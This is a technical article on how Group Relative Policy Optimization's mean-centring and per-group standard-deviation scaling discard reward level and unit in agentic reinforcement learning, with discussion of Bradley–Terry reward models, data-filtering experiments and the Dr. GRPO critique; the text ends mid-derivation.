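# Group-relative advantage normalisation and the loss of absolute reward scale in agentic reinforcement learning

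## How group-relative advantages are computed and what they cancel

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a program or a second model gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning from DeepSeek, introduced the method in February 2024. Researchers have since applied it to agents, which are models that search the web, run code or query a database while they work on a task.

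GRPO compares an attempt only with the other attempts at the same task, and it divides the difference in reward by the spread of rewards in that small sample. An attempt worth 10.1 among attempts worth 10.0 can therefore get exactly the same advantage as a success among failures. Whether this does any harm depends on which step of the calculation loses the reward scale, so this section builds the calculation up from the beginning.

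### The policy gradient and the agent's trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In reinforcement learning, this assignment of probabilities is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. A trajectory $\tau$, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, made up of the agent's text, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. It receives a reward $R(\tau)$, usually a single number at the end. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$.

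The policy gradient is the direction in which to move $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the probability of a trajectory, which is a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is everything in the model's context at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the model writes next, and the last factor is the probability that the environment responds as it did. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the $\pi_\theta$ terms of that sum contain $\theta$. All the others have a derivative of zero. What remains is

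$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,u(\tau)\big],\qquad u(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The vector $u(\tau)$ is the direction that makes $\tau$ more probable. The algorithm samples trajectories and, for each one, moves the parameters along $u(\tau)$ in proportion to its reward.

Because the environment's factors disappear from the formula, training code for agents masks the tokens that tools return. A search agent's trajectory, for example, may contain pages of retrieved text. The model could compute a probability for those tokens, but the formula does not include it because the agent did not choose them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by 1 if the agent wrote it and by 0 if a tool returned it. The returned tokens stay in the context, so the agent can still read them and act on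 them. Without the mask, the model would also learn to predict the rows of the database, which is not the purpose of the training.

Experiments agree with the derivation, though the effect is not very large. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains a model to call a search engine, compared training with and without the mask on the open model Qwen2.5-7B and found that masking gave consistently better results and more stable training. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a smaller Llama model averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering benchmarks with the mask and 34.53 without it, with no difference on two of the seven. A gain of about 1.5 points on one small model would be weak evidence by itself, and the better reason for masking is that the formula requires it.

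### Why a baseline is allowed

Pushing in proportion to the raw reward is correct on average, but individual samples are very noisy. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, each with probability one half, and the rewards are 10.1 for the first and 10.0 for the second. Its only parameter is the log-odds of the first answer, so $u$ is +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. Sampling the first answer produces a push of +5.05, and sampling the second produces −5.00. Their average, +0.025, is the true gradient. Each push is about two hundred times larger than that, and the push from the second answer, which is sampled half the time, has the wrong sign.

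Subtracting 10.05 from both rewards changes the pushes to 0.05 × 0.5 and −0.05 × −0.5. Both equal +0.025, so every sample gives exactly the right push. The number subtracted is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is called an advantage. The advantage determines how strongly, and in which direction, the update changes the probability of a trajectory.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ leaves the expected gradient alone because $u$ averages to zero. The probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so their derivatives sum to 0, and

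$$\mathbb{E}[b\,u(\tau)]=b\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=b\sum_\tau\nabla p_\theta(\tau)=0.$$

The argument requires $b$ to be independent of the trajectory it applies to. $b$ can depend on the prompt, and a good baseline does, because a reward of 0.5 is a better result on a hard task than on an easy one. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a more general sufficient condition for baselines that use extra information, which is that this information is independent of the agent's next token given the history so far.

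### The GRPO advantage

Before GRPO, the usual choice was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that reads the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

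GRPO replaces the prediction with a measurement. It samples a group of $G$ trajectories from the same prompt (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*) and takes their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j .$$

*DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages suit the way reward models are usually trained. A reward model is a network trained to imitate human or automatic judgements of quality. It usually learns from comparisons between answers to the same question, which are the only comparisons that group-relative advantages use.

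Every token that the agent wrote in trajectory $i$ receives the same $A_i$. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, write out this rule for a multi-round search agent. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, start from the same rule for a team of cooperating agents, where the whole team's outputs share one advantage. Deng and colleagues also looked at the first action of failed trajectories, usually a search query, and counted it as correct if it retrieved the same documents as the query in a successful trajectory. By about step 140 of training, about 60 per cent of these first actions were correct by that test, yet all of them received a negative advantage because of what the agent did later. This is a real defect of GRPO for agents, but it comes from spreading one reward over many actions and is unrelated to the scale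 of the reward.

The full GRPO objective also includes a clipped probability ratio and a KL penalty. The ratio is a token's new probability divided by its old one. It multiplies the advantage, and GRPO clips it so that no token's probability moves too far on one batch of samples. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with $A_i$ in place of $R$. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the algebra below ignores the clipping. The KL penalty discourages drift from a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. GRPO adds this penalty directly to the loss, outside the advantage.

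### One group of eight

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, succeeds three times, and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.375. The variance is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234, so the standard deviation is 0.484. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure has an advantage of −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$, the number of attempts, as Feng and colleagues do. Dividing by $G-1$ instead would give +1.21 and −0.72, without affecting the argument.

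Those numbers come from two operations. Centring subtracts the group mean from each reward, and standard-deviation scaling then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows them applied one at a time to three versions of the same group, in which the same three attempts score higher than the rest.

| Rewards: three attempts / five attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | After centring | After centring and scaling |
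|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 11 / 10 | 10.375 | 0.484 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 10.1 / 10.0 | 10.0375 | 0.0484 | +0.0625 / −0.0375 | +1.29 / −0.77 |

Subtracting the group mean makes the first two rows identical. The third row still differs from them by a factor of ten. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that difference and makes all three rows identical.

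Group-relative advantages stay the same if we multiply every reward in a group by a positive constant $a$ and add a constant $b$. Each reward $R_i$ becomes $aR_i+b$ and the mean becomes $a\mu+b$, so subtracting the mean cancels $b$ and leaves $a(R_i-\mu)$. The standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so dividing by it cancels $a$ and gives the original advantage, $a(R_i-\mu)/(a\sigma)=A_i$. The advantages preserve the order of the rewards but standardise the sizes of the gaps between them.

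In practice there is a small exception. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *AgentMath* (2025) does for an agent that solves mathematics problems with tools. Call it $\delta$. After the change of scale the advantage is

$$\frac{a(R_i-\mu)}{a\sigma+\delta}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta/a},$$

so $b$ still cancels exactly, while $a$ cancels only as long as $\delta/a$ is negligible beside $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is one millionth, the group with rewards of 10.0 and 10.1 shows no visible trace of it. The reward differences themselves would have to shrink to around a millionth before the original scale began to matter again.

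The invariance also affects the KL penalty. With most methods, multiplying all rewards by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards, and engineers use reward scale to adjust that balance. Under GRPO, the multiplication doesn't change the balance. *DeepSeekMath* uses a penalty coefficient of 0.04, which is always applied alongside advantages with a standard deviation of 1, however much the rewards differ.

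### Centring keeps the objective

Adding a constant to all the rewards of a prompt cannot change the expected gradient, by the same argument that permits a baseline: the extra term is $b\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, which is zero. But the group mean is not quite a legitimate baseline, since it contains the reward of the very trajectory it applies to. To see what this costs, split the trajectory's own reward off from the others:

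$$A_i^{\text{centred}}=R_i-\frac1G R_i-\frac1G\sum_{j\neq i}R_j .$$

Multiply by $u_i$ and take expectations. The first term gives $\nabla J$ and the second gives $-\nabla J/G$. The remaining terms give nothing, because the model sampled trajectory $j$ independently of trajectory $i$, so $\mathbb{E}[R_j u_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[u_i]=0$. The total is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i^{\text{centred}}u_i\big]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla J .$$

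The expected gradient keeps its direction, but its magnitude shrinks by 1/8 in a group of eight and by 1/64 in a group of 64.

An older estimator, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), avoids even this by comparing each trajectory with the mean of the others. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, proves it unbiased with the same independence argument. In the group of eight, a success is compared with a baseline of 2/7 and has an advantage of 0.714, and 7/8 of 0.714 is the 0.625 in the table. This ratio is the same for every trajectory in every sample, so the two methods differ only by a fixed factor. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out that the learning rate, the step size the engineer already chooses, can absorb it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says to expect a run with RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different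 in kind".

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, take more seriously the bias from including a trajectory's own reward in the group mean. Their agent writes code for graphics processors over several turns, and they compute a separate mean at each turn over the trajectories still valid at that point. Some trajectories end early or run out of context, so late turns have smaller groups. The bias therefore multiplies advantages by 7/8 at a turn with eight valid trajectories and by 1/2 at a turn with two, and no single learning rate can undo both. That seems right, and it is a good reason to leave the trajectory's own reward out when group sizes vary. Liu and colleagues also argue that a rare success suffers under GRPO because it raises the mean it is compared with. It does, but the advantages of failures in the same group shrink by the same proportion, so with a fixed group size the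 effect is the same as lowering the learning rate.

Leave-one-out advantages differ from mean-centred ones by a constant factor, which cancels in the original form of GRPO. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing the leave-one-out advantages by their own standard deviation gives exactly the GRPO advantages, because the factor appears in both numerator and denominator.

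### Scaling changes the objective

Division by $\sigma$ looks equally innocent, and for one prompt taken alone it nearly is: the update points the same way and has a different length. The trouble is that training covers many prompts and each has its own $\sigma$. With centring alone, the updates add up to the gradient of the average reward over prompts (times the harmless factor above). With scaling, they add up to something close to

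$$\sum_q \frac{1}{\sigma_q}\,\nabla J_q ,$$

where $q$ runs over the prompts. It is only close, because $\sigma_q$ comes from the same sampled rewards and is itself noisy.

The weights can differ a lot. A prompt with three successes in eight has a weight of 1/0.484, about 2.1. One success in eight gives a standard deviation of 0.331 and a weight of 3.0. The group with rewards of 10.0 and 10.1 has a weight of almost 21. All prompts share the same parameters, so improving performance on one can reduce it on another, and the weights determine which prompt is favoured. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this a difficulty bias: very easy and very hard prompts have small standard deviations, and dividing by them can make the gradients unstable.

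These effects arise because GRPO uses a different divisor for each prompt. Dividing every reward in the training run by one fixed number would only rescale the step. Per-prompt divisors change GRPO's objective from the average reward to another quantity, which for pass/fail tasks is roughly a stretched version of the success rate, steepest near 0 and 1.

### Level, unit and alternative

Centring and scaling each cancel a property of the reward. The reward level is where a reward stands relative to a fixed zero point, and centring removes it. The reward unit is how much a difference of a given size is worth, and scaling removes that. There is a further way for information to be absent, which neither operation causes, and it shows most clearly when the gradient appears as a sum over pairs. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives such a form for the leave-one-out version.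 In the notation used here it is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(u_i-u_j)(R_i-R_j).$$

Any constant common to all the rewards drops out of $R_i-R_j$. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, so in the group of eight only the 15 pairs of a success with a failure contribute, out of 28. In a uniform group, where all rewards are equal, no pair does. The other bracket, $u_i-u_j$, matters just as much. Suppose the agent decides with its first token whether to search, and all eight trajectories search. That decision adds the same vector to every $u_i$, so it cancels from every difference. The agent may learn a good deal from this group about how to search, but nothing about whether searching was necessary.

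Group-relative training may therefore fail because subtracting the group mean removes the reward's absolute level, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes its unit, or because the sample contains no alternative to compare against. A remedy for one of these problems does not fix the others.

A missing reward level is often harmless. If the missing constant is the same for every trajectory of a prompt, restoring it would not change the expected gradient, even though the least bad of eight bad attempts gets a positive advantage. The missing constant is a problem when it differs between trajectories. For example, if an agent gets a fixed reward of 0 for declining to answer and a score with an arbitrary zero point for answering, the choice of zero point determines whether it declines.

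Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of reward differences, which is hard to justify when some differences matter much more than others. If a saved tool call is worth 0.01 and a correct answer is worth 1, a group whose members differ only in tool calls produces advantages as large as a group whose members differ in correctness. Dropping the division, or dividing by a number that does not depend on the group, preserves the difference in scale.

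Neither the baseline nor the divisor can make up for a behaviour that is missing from the group. Suppose the agent answers without calling any tool in 1 per cent of its attempts. A group of eight then includes at least one tool-free trajectory about 8 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 about 47 per cent of the time. The other groups contain no tool-free trajectory, so they provide no comparison between using a tool and answering without one.

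## Preference-trained reward models: scores without a zero point

Centring removes the reward level, but this loses information only if the level meant something. A program that gives 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one has a meaningful zero. Most reward models don't, because they learn only from people's choices between responses to the same prompt. Their training data doesn't determine whether a score of 3.2 is good or bad.

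### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their wins and losses. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$ and a strength $e^{r(x,y)}$. The probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is the strength of $y^+$ divided by the sum of the two strengths, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of $y^+$ leaves only the difference between the scores:

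$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In Lambert's formulation, it minimises the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, $\log(1+e^{-d})$, averaged over all pairs, where $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

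Adding a number $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ multiplies both strengths by $e^{c(x)}$. This factor cancels, so $d$ and the loss do not change. The number can be different for each prompt, say 5 for a request for a poem and −40 for a request for a proof. Raising the score of $y^+$ lowers the loss at the same rate that raising the score of $y^-$ increases it, so the loss puts no pressure on the average of the two scores.

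Collecting more comparisons does not fix the zero point. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough comparisons a neural network trained on this loss approaches the true reward up to an additive constant. Their bound covers differences between the scores of compared responses, so if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant.

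### Tool use as a shared offset

The algebra holds whenever $c$ is equal on both sides of a comparison, whether or not $c$ depends on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state this more general invariance in *Poolwise*, for any offset that depends on what the responses to a prompt have in common.

If, in every training pair for an agent, either both trajectories call tools or neither does, adding any constant $k$ to the score of every tool-using trajectory leaves every difference $d$ unchanged. The data therefore cannot identify a constant bonus or penalty for using tools. This is still true when the trajectories in a pair make different numbers of calls, as long as both make at least one. Such pairs can be used to estimate the value of a fourth search compared with a third, but not the value of a first search compared with none.

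This matters when the agent being trained produces both kinds of trajectory for the same task. In the table, trajectories A and B use tools, while C and D do not. Each row is a different reward model, and all three have the same training loss.

| Offset $k$ for tool use | Scores of A and B | Scores of C and D | Centred advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 | +0.3, −0.1, +0.1, −0.3 |
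| +1 | 2.0, 1.6 | 0.8, 0.4 | +0.8, +0.4, −0.4, −0.8 |
| −1 | 0.0, −0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 | −0.2, −0.6, +0.6, +0.2 |

The second reward model trains the agent to use tools and the third trains it to avoid them. Centring does not correct this because the offset applies to only half the group. Training the reward models on pairs that compare a tool-using trajectory with a tool-free one for the same task would correct it, since $k$ then appears in the difference.

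### The unit survives

Bradley–Terry scores have a unit. A gap of 1 between two responses means a predicted 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, since $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$. A gap of 0.02 means a predicted 50.5 per cent chance. Doubling all the scores would change both predictions and therefore the loss.

This unit rests on assumptions that Sun and colleagues spell out: each response has a fixed true value, each annotator misjudges it by some personal amount, and the difference between the misjudgements of two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. The unit therefore measures how much annotators disagree. If nearly everyone dislikes a missing full stop, the gap can be large even though little is at stake. Large gaps are also hard to estimate. A gap of 10 predicts agreement of 99.995 per cent and a gap of 12 predicts 99.999 per cent, and telling these apart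 would take an enormous number of comparisons. This is why Sun and colleagues' bound on score differences loosens as the preference probability nears 0 or 1.

Standard-deviation scaling removes this unit. In a group of two trajectories whose scores differ by $d$, each score is $d/2$ from the mean and the population standard deviation is also $d/2$, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any $d$ above zero. The 73 per cent preference and the coin toss therefore have the same effect on the agent, whereas centring alone would give advantages of ±0.5 for the first and ±0.01 for the second.

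Small gaps are also the least reliable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a small reward model several times with the same settings, any two of the resulting models disagreed on the order of 15 to 19 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Most of those pairs presumably had nearly equal scores. With scaling and two samples, each such reversal would change a response's advantage from +1 to −1, however small the gap in scores.

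### Why centring suits these scores

One of the original arguments for GRPO was that it compares responses to the same question, just as the training data of a reward model do. This argument supports centring the rewards. If two reward models differ only by a prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$, preference data from within prompts cannot distinguish them, and they give the same advantages after centring. Subtracting one fixed baseline from all rewards would still give correct updates on average, but the arbitrary offsets would add noise to every update. The argument does not extend to dividing by the standard deviation, because the preference data determine the unit of reward.

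The lack of a zero point does no harm when a single reward model provides all the scores for a group of responses. It becomes a problem when those scores must share a scale with a number from another source.

A fixed penalty for tool use can be interpreted on the Bradley–Terry scale. With a penalty of 0.1, using tools is worthwhile if people would prefer the resulting answer to one produced without tools at least 52.5 per cent of the time. This holds only if the reward model has no hidden offset for tool use. If it adds an offset of $k$ to the scores of answers that use tools, the effective penalty is $0.1-k$, so $k=1$ produces a bonus of 0.9 for using tools.

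Declining to answer raises the same problem. Suppose two answers to a hard question score 0.4 and −0.2, and the training code gives a refusal 0. Only the first answer beats the refusal. Adding 1 to both scores would make both answers beat it, and subtracting 1 would make both lose to it, yet the reward model would fit its preference data equally well in all three cases. If the reward model also scored refusals, and its training pairs had compared refusals with answers, the data would determine the difference between their scores, and the training code would not need to supply a zero.

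When reward-model scores are combined with verified rewards, such as passing a program's tests, whether the missing zero point matters depends on how the two are mixed. If some prompts have a checker and others have a reward model, centring removes each prompt's offset, and only the difference in units can cause problems. If every trajectory gets the sum of a test result and a reward-model score, the offset again cancels, but the designer must still decide how many points of score a passed test is worth. A zero point becomes necessary when the two kinds of reward are given to different trajectories in one group, for example because the checker could not parse some of the answers and a reward model scored those instead.

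### Choosing across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter data. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones for further training. Responses to different prompts therefore compete with each other, and $c(x)$ directly affects which ones are kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built a test for this. It keeps the highest-scoring 30 per cent of a pool and measures the average quality of those responses with outside labels. It separately measures how well the scores rank responses to the same prompt.

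The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a public set of responses that human annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, and the test keeps 454 of these 1,512 responses. A random choice would have an average rating of 2.83, and a perfect choice 3.73. The responses chosen by six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters average 3.20 to 3.33.

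The researchers then centred the scores. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve extra responses, and subtracted the reward model's average score for those responses from the scores of the four candidates. This does not change the rankings within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It also fell for two commercial models that acted as judges, by 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Centring replaced between 23 and 50 per cent of the kept responses. The replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced.

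A second pool contains six responses to each of 541 prompts, with instructions that a program can verify, so an automatic checker replaced human ratings. Centring lowered the pass rate among kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. For 272 of the prompts, all six responses pass or all six fail, so only the level of their scores, not their ranking within the prompt, can affect the pass rate.

Three of the six reward models learned from pairwise preferences, so by the algebra above their levels are arbitrary. It is a little surprising, then, that removing the levels hurt these models on HelpSteer. They lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, while the three models that learned from ratings lost 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15. If the pairwise models' levels had been meaningless, removing them should have helped.

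The likely explanation is that one network scores all the prompts. The loss allows any $c(x)$, but the network does not fit a separate value for each prompt. If it learns from many comparisons that incomplete answers lose, it will probably give low scores to all four answers to a prompt when all are incomplete. One of the researchers' checks fits this explanation. Across prompts, the average score correlates with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, but when they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the average score that tracks human ratings therefore depends on scoring each response with its own prompt.

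The level of a reward model's scores can be useful but still unreliable across different prompts. In a later dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the six models' scores lies between prompts. Nearly all the reward models tested give lower scores to longer prompts, with no clear difference in human ratings. A cut-off that kept 30 per cent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The two datasets have different sources, so some of that rise may reflect better responses. Even so, a fixed cut-off set on one kind of task is likely to be wrong on another.

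For agent training, this suggests keeping the raw scores as well as the advantages. Advantages are fine for the update, but a developer saving good trajectories should not select them by advantage, because the best of eight poor attempts can have a higher advantage than a good attempt in a group of good ones. How much this matters is unclear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models on data filtered by raw scores and by centred scores and found no difference, but their judges were too inconsistent for this to be strong evidence either way.

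### Regression on ratings

The most direct way to fix a level is to train on ratings. If the responses to a prompt have scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, with errors $e_j=r_j-h_j$, then the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2 .$$

Adding $c(x)$ to all the scores changes only the second part of the loss, which is smallest when the average score equals the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split in a controlled experiment, training three versions of the same reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss, one used the same loss with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one dropped the second part. They did this at two model sizes with five random seeds each and tested on 1,123 other prompts.

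For the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the kept responses had an average rating of 3.345 with the correct averages, 3.234 with the shuffled ones and 3.226 with none. The version with the correct averages scored highest for every seed at both model sizes. The version without averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 76.1 per cent against 75.3, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering. Choosing responses at random gives an average rating of 2.850, so the version without averages, which had no training on levels, still achieved about three quarters of the correct version's improvement over chance.

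In a separate run on HelpSteer2 pairs, the correct-average model beat a Bradley–Terry model by 0.180 points. Only 0.060 of that comes from the averages, because the version with no averages, which like Bradley–Terry has no training on levels, beat Bradley–Terry by 0.120. The researchers had tuned the Bradley–Terry model's settings separately, which may explain part of the 0.120-point gap.

The same run shows that a level has to be informative as well as fixed. One version learned to output 1 for the preferred response of each pair and 0 for the other. The loss penalises a shift in these scores, but the average target is one half for every prompt, so it carries no information about which prompts have better answers. The responses this version kept averaged 3.054, close to Bradley–Terry's 3.042. Lambert makes a related distinction for reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model learns from answers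 individually labelled correct or incorrect and predicts the probability that an answer is correct, which is a level. If a developer instead pairs each correct answer with an incorrect one and trains with the contrastive loss, the result is still a Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't preserve the level in the labels.

Ratings require annotators to use the scale consistently from one prompt to the next, which is harder than picking the better of two responses. They also fix the absolute level of the reward only for the kinds of response that were rated. If all the rated trajectories used tools, the reward model's score for a tool-free trajectory is still an extrapolation.

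### Comparisons between prompts

Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts. The difference in scores then contains $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so the loss depends on $c$. If a chain of comparisons connects all the prompts, the scores are determined up to a single constant for the whole dataset. This is enough to select the top 30 per cent of a pool, but comparing an answer with a refusal worth 0 requires including the refusal in the comparisons as well.

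Their own reason for proposing this is to improve label quality. A model's two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the responses are close in quality. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality is distributed, comparing responses across prompts increases the average difference in quality and the share of correct labels. In their experiments, with six language models and 40,000 comparisons per run, reward models trained across prompts beat those trained within prompts. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality and mostly disappeared when one was the best of ten and the other the worst.

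This is weaker support for using the method to fix levels. They measured success by having the reward model pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, which doesn't depend on levels. Their annotators were also simulated, with an existing reward model scoring both responses and a formula adding errors. Such an annotator already has a common scale for all prompts, but it is in doubt whether people do. Many annotators would find it hard to say whether a decent poem is better than a mostly correct proof.

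### Ordinal scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the open-ended score with a rating from 1 to 9. The reward model is a language model that reads a response and assigns a probability to each of the nine digits. The probability that one response is preferred to another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's.

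Even on a bounded scale, preferences alone don't fully determine the level of the scores. If one response certainly gets a 5 and the other a 4, the predicted preference is the same as for a 9 and an 8. Both scores can move up or down together until one reaches the end of the scale. The level comes from extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, and a training step that concentrates the probability on scores of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively.

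The calibration error, which measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, was 26.7 per cent for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6 after training on preferences and 5.2 with the labels. Accuracy at choosing between responses changed little. The labels raised it from 66.1 to 67.3 per cent on a benchmark of verifiable tasks and lowered it from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench, a widely used general benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the decline to coarse labels produced by an AI model. In a role-playing task with finer, hand-made labels, all four accuracy measures improved, and adding unlabelled preference pairs from other domains improved them further, so it may be enough to label part of the data. However, the scores are no longer in Bradley–Terry units, so a gap of one rating point does not correspond to a fixed probability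 of winning.

### Whether ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need an absolute scale. Its purpose is to find better responses, so it only has to put responses in the right order, which they call order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would therefore do as well as the true reward itself.

They are right about picking the best of several responses to one prompt. Their argument also holds for filtering across prompts, but it doesn't justify an arbitrary level. Their definition requires the right order for any two responses, including responses to different prompts, and a reward model with an arbitrary $c(x)$ does not meet it.

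Penalties for actions such as searching are harder to handle because their effect depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose an agent's answer scores 0.9 after a search and 0.7 without one, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. Searching is worthwhile because it adds 0.2 to the score. Dividing the scores by ten preserves their order but shrinks the gap to 0.02, so the same penalty makes searching a mistake. Adding a verified reward to the score raises the same problem, because the balance between the two depends on the score's scale.

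Ranking outcomes correctly is also not enough when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are for agents, even if there is no second reward. Suppose one search query always leads to an answer worth 0.6, and another leads half the time to a perfect answer worth 1 and half the time to a useless one worth 0. The first query is better on average, at 0.6 against 0.5. Cubing the rewards keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 0.216 and 0.5, so policy-gradient training would now favour the second query.

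## Dividing by the standard deviation: the Dr. GRPO critique

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a success count for more on some tasks than on others, even when every task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called this a bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and removed the division. Later papers have worked out exactly what the division does to pass/fail rewards, and one of them defends it.

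### The difficulty-bias charge

In March 2025, many researchers were trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model. Its answers grew longer during training, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the GRPO loss was partly responsible. They objected to dividing each answer's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, and to dividing by the standard deviation, which they blamed for the difficulty bias towards very easy and very hard questions. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions.

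The standard deviation does not appear in the gradient of the expected reward when the group mean is the baseline, so maximising expected reward gives no reason to divide by it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but practitioners usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch of questions, which gives every question the same divisor.

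Their experiment provides much less evidence about the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions and the experiment can't separate their effects. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers on five benchmarks much shorter, with little change in how well the model reasoned. The division by length is the more obvious cause of long wrong answers.

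The paper's headline result has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 processors. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 per cent before training, with the same prompt format, to 43.3 per cent, a record for a model of its size. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving 5 to solving 13. The result shows that training works well without the division, but not that the division does harm.

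### The size of an update

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how dividing by the standard deviation affects a single group. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ trajectories succeed, with at least one success and one failure. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the variance is $\sigma^2=k(G-k)/G^2$. Each success therefore has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and each failure has advantage $-k/(G\sigma)$.

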